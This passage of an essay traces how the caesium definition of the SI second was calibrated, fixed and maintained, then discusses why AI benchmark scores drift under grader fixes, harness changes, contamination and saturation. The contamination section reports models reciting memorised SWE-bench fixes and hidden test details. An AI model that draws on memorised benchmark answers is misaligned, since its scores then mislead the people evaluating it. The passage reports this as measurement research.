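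To get the final number, Markowitz and his colleagues looked for the caesium frequency, in cycles per ephemeris second, that made atomic time follow the Moon most closely from June 1955 to June 1958. In 1958 they published a value of 9,192,631,770 cycles, with a probable error of 20. Nicholson and Sadler (1966), in *Atomic Standards of Frequency and the Second of Ephemeris Time*, say the comparison began at the start of 1954, but the caesium clock did not exist then, so only the observations of the Moon can go back that far.

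In the same online discussion as Allen, Swed (2019) quotes Tom Van Baak's summary of the 1958 paper, which lists four values ending in 761, 767, 772 and 780. Their average is 770, and Van Baak took their standard deviation, about 8 cycles, as the precision of the result. The published error of 20 cycles seems more realistic, because the four values probably share some photographs and all depend on the same lunar tables. An error common to all four would not show up in their scatter.

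### Where the twenty cycles came from

An error of 20 cycles is about 2 parts in a billion. The US National Bureau of Standards (NBS) attributed it to the limited precision of the astronomical measurements and noted that frequencies could be compared with caesium to within 0.2 cycles. The details of the experiment support this explanation.

The radio link was more accurate than its monthly results suggested. Essen's report includes 19 months of comparisons, made through time signals, between the Teddington clock and an American caesium standard in Washington. In single months the American standard seemed to run anywhere from 18 parts in 10 billion slow to 28 parts in 10 billion fast (equivalent to 26 cycles). But these errors largely cancelled out, and the average over the whole period was less than 1 part in 10 billion.

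Errors in locating the Moon were harder to average out. According to Markowitz's half-yearly figures, ET minus UT was 30.50 seconds in early 1957, 31.37 in late 1957 and 30.96 in early 1958. By the caesium clocks, the difference should have grown by about a quarter of a second each half-year, so most of the jump and the fall after it came from these errors. The Moon is not a perfect sphere, and it rocks slightly as it orbits, so the camera recorded a slightly different outline each night. Markowitz had corrected for part of this effect but was still waiting for a detailed survey of the Moon's edge.

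If these errors left the total change over three years uncertain by 0.3 seconds, the uncertainty was 0.1 seconds a year, or 29 cycles by the Dublin formula. The lunar errors alone could therefore account for the published error. A longer overlap would have reduced it, since the same 0.3 seconds spread over ten years is only 9 cycles, whereas a better clock would hardly have helped.

### From a measured number to an exact one

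Laboratories began to use the new value at once. In *Time Scales*, Essen recounts that the Naval Observatory built an atomic time scale on it and extended the scale back to 1956. NPL adopted it for its radio transmissions in place of 830, though it deliberately ran the signals slightly off frequency to keep them close to UT2. Older frequency measurements needed only one small correction, because both values referred to the same atom. A laboratory that had measured an oscillator at exactly 1,000,000 hertz with Essen's first value could multiply by the ratio of the two numbers and get 999,999.9935 hertz. As Lick Observatory's *Early atomic time scales* describes, this also let people go back to the earlier caesium observations after 1958 and construct atomic time from them.

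The official change took nine more years. *Frequency Time Standards* (Electronics World, 1964) reported that in December 1963 the committee advising on the definition of the second recommended caesium as a provisional standard. In October 1964 the International Committee for Weights and Measures assigned the caesium transition a frequency of 9,192,631,770 hertz, for temporary use. Nicholson and Sadler pointed out that the second was still the ephemeris second. Physicists could now treat the frequency as exact in the laboratory, but under the official definition it was still a measurement with an error of 20 hertz.

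The step was temporary partly because caesium had rivals. Hudson wrote in 1965 that nobody had yet decided whether caesium would be the ultimate basis for atomic timekeeping, and called the hydrogen maser, another kind of atomic clock, "a top competitor". In October 1967 the General Conference on Weights and Measures chose caesium, defining the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of its radiation.

| Period | Fixed by decision | Known only by measurement |
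|---|---|---|
| 1956–1964 | The ephemeris second | The caesium frequency |
| 1964–1967 | The ephemeris second, and a working value for caesium | How well the two agreed |
| Since 1967 | The caesium frequency | The length of the ephemeris second |

Before 1967, physicists were unsure by 20 cycles, or 2 parts in a billion, how many caesium cycles there were in a second. Making the number exact moved that uncertainty to the length of the ephemeris second. If somebody later showed that an ephemeris second contained 9,192,631,790 cycles, the SI second would stay the same, and ephemeris time would lose about 0.07 seconds a year against atomic time.

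According to Physics Today's *Second No Longer Ephemeral* (1968), the Conference chose the definition to make the new second indistinguishable from the old one. A rounder number such as 9,192,632,000 would have been easier to remember, but it would have changed the second by 25 parts in a billion. That change would have been over ten times the error of the calibration and thousands of times the differences between the best caesium clocks, which by then agreed to a few parts in a trillion.

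Some astronomers still objected. In August 1967 two commissions of the International Astronomical Union asked the Conference to mention in the definition that the ephemeris second remained part of the Union's system of constants, but the Conference left this out. A report by the Union's time commission, *31. Time (L'Heure)*, records protests from Clemence, Sadler, Fricke and one other astronomer. Fricke suggested that astronomers should always write "ephemeris second" in full where it might be confused with the atomic second.

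### Was the detour through the sky necessary?

Essen's clock was already running when the International Committee adopted the ephemeris second in 1956, and the calibration was two years old when the General Conference ratified the unit in 1960. Many physicists thought the unit was obsolete from the start. *The Scandal of Ephemeris Time*, a paper for a history of science conference in July 2026, describes their frustration and notes that later histories have often called the choice "ridiculous". It argues instead that the committees adopted the ephemeris second because of atomic clocks. The unit could not be realized directly, and it needed a better timekeeper than the available quartz clocks.

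The Dublin minutes lend this some support. In the last step of the instructions that Essen helped write for physicists, an atomic standard supplied the second. Values of ET minus UT took a long time to become available, and quartz clocks would have drifted in the meantime, so the ephemeris second would have been of little use in a laboratory without something like a caesium clock.

But atomic clocks can't explain where the idea came from, because Clemence's proposal and the votes of 1952 and 1954 came before Essen's clock worked. The argument is more convincing about why the committees went ahead in 1955 and 1956 than about why astronomers first wanted the unit.

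If the physicists had got their way in 1955, the obvious definition of the second would have been Essen's 9,192,631,830 cycles. The second would then have had a constant, accessible and final definition twelve years earlier than it did. Atomic time and ephemeris time would have separated by about 0.2 seconds a year, so astronomers would have had to convert between them. This would have been a minor nuisance, since they already converted between ET and UT.

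The better reason for waiting was that Essen's clock had hardly been tested against others. Danjon remarked in Dublin that another laboratory might find different values for the last three digits. Spencer Jones, who chaired the meeting, mentioned two caesium standards at Columbia University that agreed to 1 part in 10 billion, but only with each other. By the spring of 1958 Essen had compared his clock directly with three American beam tubes and found differences of 2.2, 3.2 and 1.5 parts in 10 billion. After that there was much less reason to wait, except perhaps to find a better atom, so the physicists' complaint about the delay from 1958 to 1967 seems stronger than their complaint about the decision of 1956. The delay had little effect on their work, because they were already using caesium.

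### Checking the number afterwards

In 1964 Anna Stoyko of the Bureau International de l'Heure, who had more years of data than the original team, found 9,192,631,799 cycles per ephemeris second, as Allen reports. This is 29 more than the value the International Committee assigned to caesium that year. With a probable error of 20, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time, so her result did not contradict the earlier one. There is also a more specific explanation for the gap.

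Stoyko may have used ET0, the time read from the old lunar tables, which differs from ET1, the time read from the tables as astronomers corrected them after 1964. According to the time commission's report, the largest term in the difference is

$$\text{ET1} - \text{ET0} = 0.426 \sin\Omega \ \text{seconds} + \text{smaller terms},$$

where Ω is the direction of the Moon's ascending node, the point where the Moon crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit going north. The node takes 18.6 years to go round. Between the middle of 1955 and the start of 1964 it moved nearly halfway, and the sine went from almost −1 to almost +1. ET0 therefore lost about 0.84 seconds against ET1 in eight and a half years, or 0.1 seconds a year. That makes each ET0 second too long by 29 cycles.

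Stoyko probably used the old tables and data from about those years. If so, the error in the tables accounts for the whole gap between 770 and 799. This explanation fits her later finding, made with the corrected tables, that ephemeris time and atomic time had run at the same rate from 1955 to 1966, with a constant difference of 31.868 seconds.

The same error must have affected the 1958 calibration, which also used the old tables. Over those three years it should have raised the result by about 20 cycles. The result was not too high, so other errors probably cancelled most of this increase by luck, which the team could not have known.

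In *Comparisons of ET(solar), ET(lunar), UT, and TDT*, Markowitz (1988) used an analysis of 36,000 occasions between 1955 and 1975 when the Moon passed in front of a star. Setting aside short-term errors in the tables, he found that the lunar ephemeris second had contained 1.6 cycles fewer than the defined number at the start of 1957 and 0.3 more at the start of 1967. By luck, the two seconds had agreed to about 1 part in 10 billion, a difference at least ten times smaller than the published error.

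Astronomers had measured this second from the Moon, although the official definition referred to the Sun. Markowitz also compared the SI second with solar observations from 1835 to 1982, but could show only that the two seconds were equal to within 1 part in a billion. Two reasonable ways of fitting the data disagreed about which second was longer. In effect, the physicists had copied the realization of the ephemeris second, and we know much less precisely how well they copied its definition.

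### Are the two kinds of time the same?

After Essen's talk in Dublin, Clemence asked whether the astronomical and physical time scales were "of the same nature", which he called a fundamental problem. He thought only long experience could answer this. Spencer Jones mentioned a letter to *Nature* in which the geophysicist Edward Bullard had made a similar point. Atomic standards might be very precise and still fail to agree with astronomical time, perhaps because the relation between them changed as the universe aged.

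The worry made physical sense because gravity governs the motion of the planets, while electrical and quantum effects govern the caesium atom. If gravity slowly became weaker relative to those effects, the number of caesium cycles in a year would gradually change, even if both kinds of clock worked perfectly. The correct number of cycles per ephemeris second would then depend on the date.

The 1958 calibration could not settle this, because even a change of 1 part in 10 billion a year would have moved the count by only about three cycles over the three years, far too little to detect with an error of 20 cycles. *Astronomical and atomic time involved in the observation of artificial satellites*, written a few years later, still treats the question as open and suggests using satellites to study it.

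Markowitz returned to the question in 1988. His solar observations suggested that the second based on the Earth's orbit was getting longer, compared with the atomic second, by 2.4 ± 2.0 parts in 100 billion a year, which he did not regard as good evidence of a real change. The test is weaker than 147 years of data might suggest, because there were no caesium clocks before 1955 and he had to use the Moon to extend atomic time backwards. For most of the 147 years he was comparing one orbit with another, and a change in gravity would have affected both.

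## What has been changed since 1967, and what was held fixed?

The number 9,192,631,770 has not changed since the General Conference wrote it into the definition of the second in 1967, but keeping it useful has taken a good deal of work. Astronomers had to replace ephemeris time, timekeepers found that the world's atomic clocks were collectively running fast, and the definition itself turned out to be incomplete.

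### From ephemeris time to Terrestrial Time

Astronomers kept using ephemeris time (ET) after the ephemeris second was replaced, because they still needed a time scale that extended back before the first caesium clock. *Sessions mixtes 31 et 4*, the record of a joint session of two astronomical commissions, describes a resolution that Sadler proposed and Clemence supported, which emphasized that astronomers still had to observe both universal time (UT) and ET. Essen doubted that anyone could measure a significant difference between atomic time and ET. The astronomer T. C. Van Flandern pointed out that such a measurement would help identify the effect of tidal friction.

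ET also ignored relativity. A clock's rate depends on its speed and on the gravity around it, and the Earth moves faster and is closer to the Sun in January than in July, so clocks on Earth run slightly slow in January and slightly fast in July compared with their average over the year. The accumulated difference never exceeds about 1.7 milliseconds. That was far too small for astronomers to notice when they read the time from the Moon, so they used ET both for observations made on Earth and for the equations of planetary motion.

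In 1976 the International Astronomical Union separated the two uses. Terrestrial Dynamical Time (TDT) was for observers on Earth, and Barycentric Dynamical Time (TDB) was for motion around the solar system's centre of mass. The Union required the difference between them to be purely periodic, so that they would never drift apart. TDT used the SI second at sea level, which gave it the same rate as International Atomic Time (TAI). For its origin, the Union decided that the start of 1 January 1977 in TAI was exactly 1977 January 1.0003725 in TDT. In seconds, the odd fraction of a day is

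$$0.0003725 \times 86{,}400 = 32.184.$$

Timekeepers had started atomic time in step with UT in 1958, when ET was already about 32 seconds ahead. The offset between TDT and atomic time let astronomers continue a series of ET dates in TDT. Without it, their tables would have jumped by half a minute, during which the Moon moves almost 18 arcseconds.

In 1991 the Union renamed TDT as Terrestrial Time (TT), because "dynamical" was a misleading word for a scale that came from atoms. The rate of TT still depended on sea level, which surveyors keep measuring better and which changes as ice melts. In 2000 the Union replaced sea level in the definition with an exact number, setting TT to run slower by 6.969290134 parts in 10 billion than an idealized time free of the Earth's own gravity. It chose the number to match the best estimate of sea level, but later revisions of that estimate do not affect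 TT.

### Keeping atomic time at the right rate

BIPM computes TAI by first averaging about 450 clocks, mostly commercial caesium clocks and hydrogen masers, to produce a free-running time scale. It then compares the scale's rate with a few of the best laboratory standards and steers it to agree with them, according to the Consultative Committee for Time and Frequency's *Frequently Asked Questions concerning the Redefinition of the Second*.

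Averaging makes a scale steady, but the average can still run at the wrong rate. By the mid-1970s the best caesium standards showed that TAI's second was too short by about one part in a trillion, or 32 microseconds a year. The Bureau International de l'Heure, which then ran the scale, lengthened the second by that amount from 1 January 1977. Most of the error must have had causes other than altitude, although some accounts attribute all of it to altitude because clocks run faster higher up and many laboratories are well above sea level. A clock gains only 1.1 parts in 10 trillion for each kilometre of height, so the average clock would have had to be nine kilometres up to explain the whole error. Even the laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, is at only about 1.6 kilometres.

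The Bureau corrected the rate only from that day on and left earlier TAI dates alone, because people had already used them to record measurements. BIPM has kept to this policy, but it also publishes a separate scale, TT(BIPM), for work that needs the most uniform time, such as timing pulsars. Each year it recalculates this scale from the beginning with what has been learned since, and adds the year to the name. The recalculated scale has moved about 28 microseconds away from TAI. Users can choose either scale, and the names make the two hard to confuse.

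### The temperature of the atom

The 1967 definition specified the atom and the transition but not a temperature. Radiation from warm surroundings slightly lowers the caesium frequency. At room temperature the shift is about 17 parts in $10^{15}$, or 0.00016 cycles out of more than nine billion. The shift grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a laboratory at 30 °C and another at 20 °C would disagree by about 2 parts in $10^{15}$, even though both followed the definition exactly.

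In 1997 CIPM stated that the definition refers to a caesium atom at rest at 0 kelvin. (CCTF's slides, *Roadmap towards a redefinition of the SI second*, give the date as 1999.) No laboratory can reach absolute zero, so physicists measure the temperature around the atoms and calculate the correction. As CCTF explains, the change altered the measured ratios between caesium and other frequency standards. It had no practical effect on routine work, because the links between laboratories had much larger errors.

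After the clarification, the same number of cycles marked out a very slightly different second in any laboratory that had not been making the correction. Whether this counts as a change of definition is partly a matter of words. The physicists who wrote the 1967 text presumably meant an undisturbed atom, and the clarification removed a choice they had left open by accident. When the General Conference reworded all the base units in 2018, it added the word "unperturbed" to the main text. The resolution "abrogated" the old definition of the second from 20 May 2019 but kept the number of cycles the same.

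### Why there were leap seconds

The SI second took its length from the average solar second in Newcomb's observations, which ran from 1750 to 1892. By the time the SI second came into use, the Earth was turning more slowly.

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time everywhere, counts atomic seconds. From 1972, timekeepers kept it within 0.9 seconds of UT by occasionally adding a leap second at the end of June or December. They had added 27 by the end of 2016, so the average day over those 45 years was about 1.6 milliseconds longer than 86,400 SI seconds. Leap seconds would have been necessary even if the Earth had stopped slowing in 1972, because an excess of that size adds up to a full second about every 600 days.

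A longer second would have reduced the net number of leap seconds over the 45 years from 27 to one. At the start of 1958 a UT second contained about 9,192,631,939 caesium cycles, 169 more than the number in the definition. A clock counting seconds of that length would have lost 0.58 seconds a year against one counting SI seconds, or 26 seconds over the whole period. But adopting the longer second would have changed every existing frequency measurement by 18 parts in a billion, and the benefit would not have lasted, because the Earth's rotation is irregular. The Earth has sped up again, and since about 2020 the average day has been close to 86,400 SI seconds. With the longer second, clocks would now be falling behind the Earth by more than half a second a year, and timekeepers would have to remove seconds.

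On 15 October 2026 the General Conference, meeting in Versailles, voted to end leap seconds. 罗 (2026) reports in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, for the Xinhua news agency, that from 20 May 2027 UTC will run continuously and may differ from UT by up to 3,600 seconds, or one hour. In *Resolution 4* (CGPM, 2022), the previous conference had asked for a plan to raise the limit by 2035.

The date moved because the Earth has recently been spinning faster. If this continued, timekeepers might have to remove a second from UTC, which they have never done. According to CIPM's *Session II of the 114th meeting*, held in mid-2025, industrial groups tested commercial equipment and found that most of it could not handle a negative leap second correctly. The committee also heard that companies might abandon UTC for another time scale if the change took too long. By March 2026, most member states' representatives wanted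 the change as soon as possible, according to CIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026).

The committee had considered limits of 100 seconds, expected to last about a century, and one hour, expected to last about a millennium. The Chinese newspaper article *国际计量局通过决议* (钟, 2026) cites experts who think reaching an hour could take more than 3,000 years. The committee's figure seems more likely, because at the rate of slowing that astronomers estimated around 1950, the gap would reach an hour after about eleven centuries.

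People who need the Earth's orientation, such as astronomers, will have to look up a larger correction. Internet services can already supply it, but some radio stations broadcast it in a code that only goes up to 0.9 seconds. CIPM reports that the stations have until 2040 to change the code, and that some will stop sending the correction once it passes one second. The vote removes an adjustment that had kept two scales with different units close together, and leaves the SI second and TAI unchanged.

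### Clocks that are better than the unit

An optical clock uses light instead of microwaves. A strontium clock's light oscillates about 429 trillion times a second, nearly 47,000 times as fast as caesium's radiation, so a disturbance of a given number of hertz is a much smaller fraction of the clock's frequency. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of the SI Second Defined by Geometric Mean of Multiple Clock*, put the uncertainty of the best caesium clocks at 1 to 2 parts in $10^{16}$. The uncertainty of the best optical clocks is two to three orders of magnitude lower.

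Physicists can't express all of that accuracy in seconds, because caesium still defines the second. *Defining the SI Second via Option 2* (Lodewyck and Ido, 2025) gives the frequency of strontium as 429,228,004,229,872.992 hertz, based on international measurements from 2021. The relative uncertainty is 96 parts in $10^{18}$, nearly all of it from caesium. If a frequency of ytterbium defined the second instead, strontium's would be uncertain by only 6.6 parts in $10^{18}$, because physicists can compare the two optical clocks directly. Essen had a similar problem in 1955, when he could use his clock to compare two oscillators far better than anyone could state their frequencies in ephemeris seconds.

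Optical clocks already help to steer TAI. LNE-OP's *Optical clocks steering TAI* (2026) reports that a strontium clock in Paris did so for a year, until April 2026, with a total uncertainty of about 2 parts in $10^{16}$. That is no better than a good caesium clock's uncertainty, and it could hardly be much better, because the official strontium frequency is based on comparisons with caesium.

The CCTF wants any new definition of the second to bring an immediate improvement of 10 to 100 times and to preserve continuity with the caesium second. It has set eight criteria that metrologists must meet before the change.

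| Criterion | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Accurate optical clocks | Uncertainties of about 2 parts in $10^{18}$ or less |
| Agreement between clocks | Independent measurements of frequency ratios that agree to about 5 parts in $10^{18}$ |
| Continuity with caesium | Measurements of the optical frequencies against the best caesium clocks |
| Contributions to atomic time | Optical clocks that calibrate TAI regularly |
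| Comparison over distance | Links between laboratories that are good enough and can be kept running |
| Knowledge of local gravity | Heights known to about a centimetre, which changes a clock's rate by 1 part in $10^{18}$ |
| Room for improvement | A definition that better clocks can realize later |
| Access | Ways for laboratories and users to obtain the new second |

The two numerical thresholds for accuracy and agreement are from *Development of a Second ¹⁷¹Yb⁺ Ion Optical Clock at NPL* (Senaviratne, 2026), which reports that an ytterbium-ion clock at Britain's National Physical Laboratory has already met the accuracy threshold. Comparing distant clocks is harder. Laboratories usually compare clocks through navigation satellites, and the CCTF does not expect this method to become good enough for optical clocks. Optical fibres work over about 1,000 kilometres, but links between continents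 are still a subject of research.

To keep the length of the second continuous, metrologists would re-anchor it as they did in 1967, this time by measuring the new reference in caesium seconds. Caesium's frequency would then be the measured quantity, with an uncertainty of about 1 part in $10^{16}$. An error of that size would take about 300 million years to add up to one second, and it is 20 million times smaller than the published uncertainty of the 1958 calibration. Caesium would remain in use as a secondary standard, an approved way to realize the second through a recommended frequency. The added uncertainty would be noticeable only in the very best caesium clocks, and nobody would have to replace an existing one.

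The decision on a new definition of the second has already been delayed. In *Resolution 5* (2022), the General Conference (CGPM) asked for a proposal in 2026 on which atom or group of atoms to use, with adoption in 2030. Noël Dimarcq, the president of CCTF, told CIPM in 2025 that there would be no such choice in 2026, because experts had not agreed on the type of definition or the atom. He added that users urgently needed an end to leap seconds but had no urgent need for a new second.

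CIPM's *Convocation of the 28th meeting of the General Conference* (2026) includes a draft resolution, "On the future definition of the second", in the agenda for Versailles. According to CCTF, the draft provides for continued work towards a proposal in 2030. The list of resolutions in BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) skips number 4, which is presumably this one, so the list does not show whether delegates adopted it. CCTF plans to settle on one proposal in 2028 and 2029, and the General Conference would vote in 2030 if the experts agree and the criteria are met.

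### One atom or several?

Under the CCTF's option 1, metrologists would replace caesium with a single optical transition and fix its frequency. The new definition would be easy to understand because it would have the same form as the present one. But several laboratories have spent decades working on different atoms, and none is clearly the best choice. If a much better clock appeared ten years later, metrologists would have to repeat the whole process.

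Option 2 would use several transitions at once, through a weighted geometric mean of their frequencies:

$$\prod_k \nu_k^{\,w_k} = N\ \text{Hz}.$$

Here $\nu_k$ is the frequency of transition $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight, with the weights adding up to one. Metrologists would choose the fixed number $N$ so that the new second matched the old.

To illustrate the formula, suppose that two invented atoms, A and B, run at 400 and 900 hertz, measured in old seconds. With equal weights, $N$ is the square root of 400 × 900, which is 600. Laboratories can measure the ratio of the two frequencies, 2.25, without any definition of the second. Only one pair of frequencies has that ratio and a geometric mean of 600, so A must run at 400 hertz and B at 900. A laboratory that has only one kind of clock can use the recommended frequency for that atom.

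Now suppose better measurements put the ratio 0.2% higher. If A alone defined the second, A would stay at 400 and B would move to 901.8. The equally weighted mean splits the correction equally between the two atoms, so A moves to 399.6 and B to 900.9.

Lodewyck and Ido, who favour this approach, used the 2021 measurements to calculate weights proportional to one over the square of each clock's uncertainty, so better clocks count for more. Ytterbium received 0.549, the aluminium ion 0.249 and strontium 0.166. Six other transitions shared the remaining 0.036, including 0.001 for caesium. Better measurements of other atoms since then would probably shift these figures. The table shows how uncertain each atom's recommended frequency would be, in parts in $10^{18}$.

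| Atom | The clocks' own uncertainty | Caesium definition | Ytterbium alone | Strontium alone | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 95 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Ytterbium | 3.2 | 96 | 0 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Aluminium ion | 4.7 | 96 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Strontium | 5.8 | 96 | 6.6 | 0 | 5.1 |

If a single atom defines the second, laboratories that own the right clock have no uncertainty of this kind and all the others have more. If the mean defines it, every laboratory has some, though for the three leading atoms it is smaller than the clocks' own uncertainty, and only slightly smaller for strontium. The CCTF lists other drawbacks of the mean. The second would no longer have a primary standard, a laboratory working in isolation would find it harder to realize, and people are used to a unit with one reference.

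The weights could be permanent (option 2a) or open to revision (option 2b). Permanent weights would give a definition as fixed as the present one, but they would become outdated as some clocks improved faster than others. CIPM could update revisable weights to reflect those improvements without a new vote by the General Conference. When the weights changed, CIPM would recalculate $N$ so that every recommended frequency stayed the same, and no clock would have to be adjusted that day.

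The length of the second can change without a visible jump. Suppose that CIPM changes the invented atoms' weights from 0.5 each to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. $N$ becomes about 433.8, and the recommended frequencies remain 400 and 900. If physicists later find that the ratio was 0.2% higher all along, A's correct frequency is 399.6 hertz under the old weights but 399.92 under the new ones. The second therefore became 0.08% longer on the day of the change, although nobody could have detected it. With real clocks, such a step would be a few parts in $10^{18}$ at most, but repeated changes could add up. Changing the weights in a composite AI index carries a similar risk, with far larger uncertainties.

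Lodewyck and Ido describe the weighted mean as ready to implement, because it relies on calculations that metrologists already perform. Dimarcq told CIPM that he did not expect it to be ready before 2030. They may have been thinking of different things, since the calculation exists but CCTF says that nobody has yet established a process for updating the weights and $N$. The lack of a process seems the more serious obstacle, because laboratories would have an interest in the weight given to the atom they had invested in.

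### If somebody finds an error later

Physicists may someday discover an effect that has been shifting one kind of optical clock. CCTF compares this possibility with damage to the old prototype kilogram, after which "The weight of the Universe would change". It considers such a discovery unlikely because so many comparisons are required beforehand, and thinks the effect on ordinary measurements would be negligible, as it was in 1997.

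The size of the error would depend on how the second is defined. If an unnoticed effect had shifted one kind of clock by 10 parts in $10^{18}$, the second that laboratories realize with Lodewyck and Ido's weights would be wrong by the following amounts, in parts in $10^{18}$.

| Clock with the error | Ytterbium alone defines the second | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ytterbium | 10 | 5.5 |
| Aluminium ion | 0 | 2.5 |
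| Strontium | 0 | 1.7 |

The zeros arise because, if ytterbium defines the second, laboratories measure strontium's frequency against ytterbium. That measurement already includes any unnoticed shift in the strontium clocks, so the shift cancels when laboratories use those clocks to produce seconds. With the weighted mean, an error in any of the atoms affects everyone a little, so Lodewyck and Ido describe mistakes under option 2 as more probable but less harmful. If the three clocks were equally likely to have the error, its average effect would be nearly the same under both definitions, because their weights add up to almost one. The mean mainly protects against the worst case, and it would not help against an effect that shifted every atom by the same proportion.

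If the weights were fixed, the faulty atom would keep its full weight until the General Conference changed the definition, but the CIPM could reduce a revisable weight sooner. Metrologists might not need either change if they understood the effect well enough to correct for it.

CCTF's comparison with the kilogram is a little too pessimistic. The prototype's mass was one kilogram by definition, whatever happened to it, so there was no error to correct. The second is defined by an undisturbed atom, so when physicists discover a new disturbance, they can calculate the error it causes in the clocks and remove it. They can correct old measurements in the same way if the laboratories recorded which atom they used and which corrections they had already made.

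## Why do scores under one benchmark's name stop being comparable?

An AI score depends on many conditions, and much of what it depends on can change within a year while the benchmark keeps its name. Laboratories can correct an old frequency measurement because it depends on only a few conditions, such as the atom and its temperature.

### Corrected tasks and graders

In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found mistakes in two problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grader. Epoch regraded the models' saved answers, and five OpenAI models gained credit for the problem. The other problem was misstated, so the old answers were useless. Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two solved it. Each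 of the tier's 48 problems is worth 2.1 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Pro benefited from both corrections, so its score could have risen by 4.2 points without any change to the model.

Grading errors are easier to repair than changes to a task's wording, because maintainers can regrade stored answers even after a company has withdrawn the model. If a task is reworded, they have to run the model again.

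Strict grading rules can also change scores a lot. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions with four options each, so guessing should give about 25%. Epoch AI found that three older models scored only 13% to 15% because they often didn't write their answers in the required form.

Some benchmarks use an AI model to grade answers, and the company that provides the model can update or withdraw it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, notes that the same set of answers can receive different scores when one AI judge replaces another. Nobody can calculate that difference in advance, so maintainers have to measure it by running both judges on the same stored answers while the old judge is still available.

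### The harness

The largest measured effects come from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

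| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness added 36 points at the highest effort and more than 80 at low effort, so no fixed correction would convert one harness's scores into the other's.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of the later model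 showed an effect in the same direction.

Readers easily miss such differences. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, but Astra's came from a different one. On the standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, which is about eight times Sol's rather than about thirteen times. ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of harness and labels them.

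### One name, several models

A model's name alone doesn't identify the configuration that was tested. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scores from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the effort setting. In the Provider Adapter, the same settings change the score by about three points.

Testers also reach models through different services. Zhu and colleagues note that the same model weights can produce different outputs when different software runs them. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers and found that it did as well on public benchmarks there as on DeepSeek's own servers. But the connection failed so often that Epoch scored the model on 100 randomly chosen FrontierMath problems instead of the full set.

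Connection failures can lower a score. When Epoch tested Grok 4 in July 2025, they affected 8 of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems, and the scoring rules generally counted these as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. Without the failures it could have scored up to 19%, but it probably would not have solved many of the eight, since it solved only one of the other 40.

After a company replaces the model behind a name, outsiders can no longer run the old model, so they can't easily measure how much the change affected scores.

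### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. The test stays the same but becomes easier for models trained on them, as an eye chart does for a patient who has memorised it.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from the public history of open-source software, so models can easily pick up the solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to extract test material from three other models. For each task, GPT-5 received the description and the correct fix, and had 15 turns to question the other model in different ways. A separate model judged how much of the test material the answers revealed. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, recited the corrected line of code and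 its line number.

When a model recites a fix, we know it has seen the fix, but not how much that raised its score. The best evidence of the effect's size comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that the software had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the score. Some may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

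Theory Delta, an unsigned online guide, cites research in which models did three times better on SWE-bench Verified than on other Python benchmarks. That comparison is hard to interpret, since the other benchmarks may have been harder.

A cleaner comparison is between problems in the same benchmark that a company has seen and ones it hasn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see the solutions to most of its problems, but Epoch AI holds back the rest. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions OpenAI has, and 42% of those held back. In Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 55% of the held-back problems and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that OpenAI's access had helped.

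### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. This problem is different because the reference hasn't moved. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the top three models on 1 September 2026 scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the second and third models are one task apart. The standard error of a score near 97% is about 0.8 points, so the order of the three means very little.

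Such a test still works for weaker models. A score of 40% from two years ago is still lower than a score of 60%, and neither needs correcting. Similarly, a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms is accurate up to that weight but shows the same reading for everyone above it.

Drift calls for a correction, but when models saturate a benchmark, evaluators need a harder test. That test is a new reference, so someone has to relate its scores to the old ones. Errors in the old test also matter more when scores are close to the maximum, because a model that can solve almost every task will fail mainly on the broken ones.

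### SWE-bench Verified

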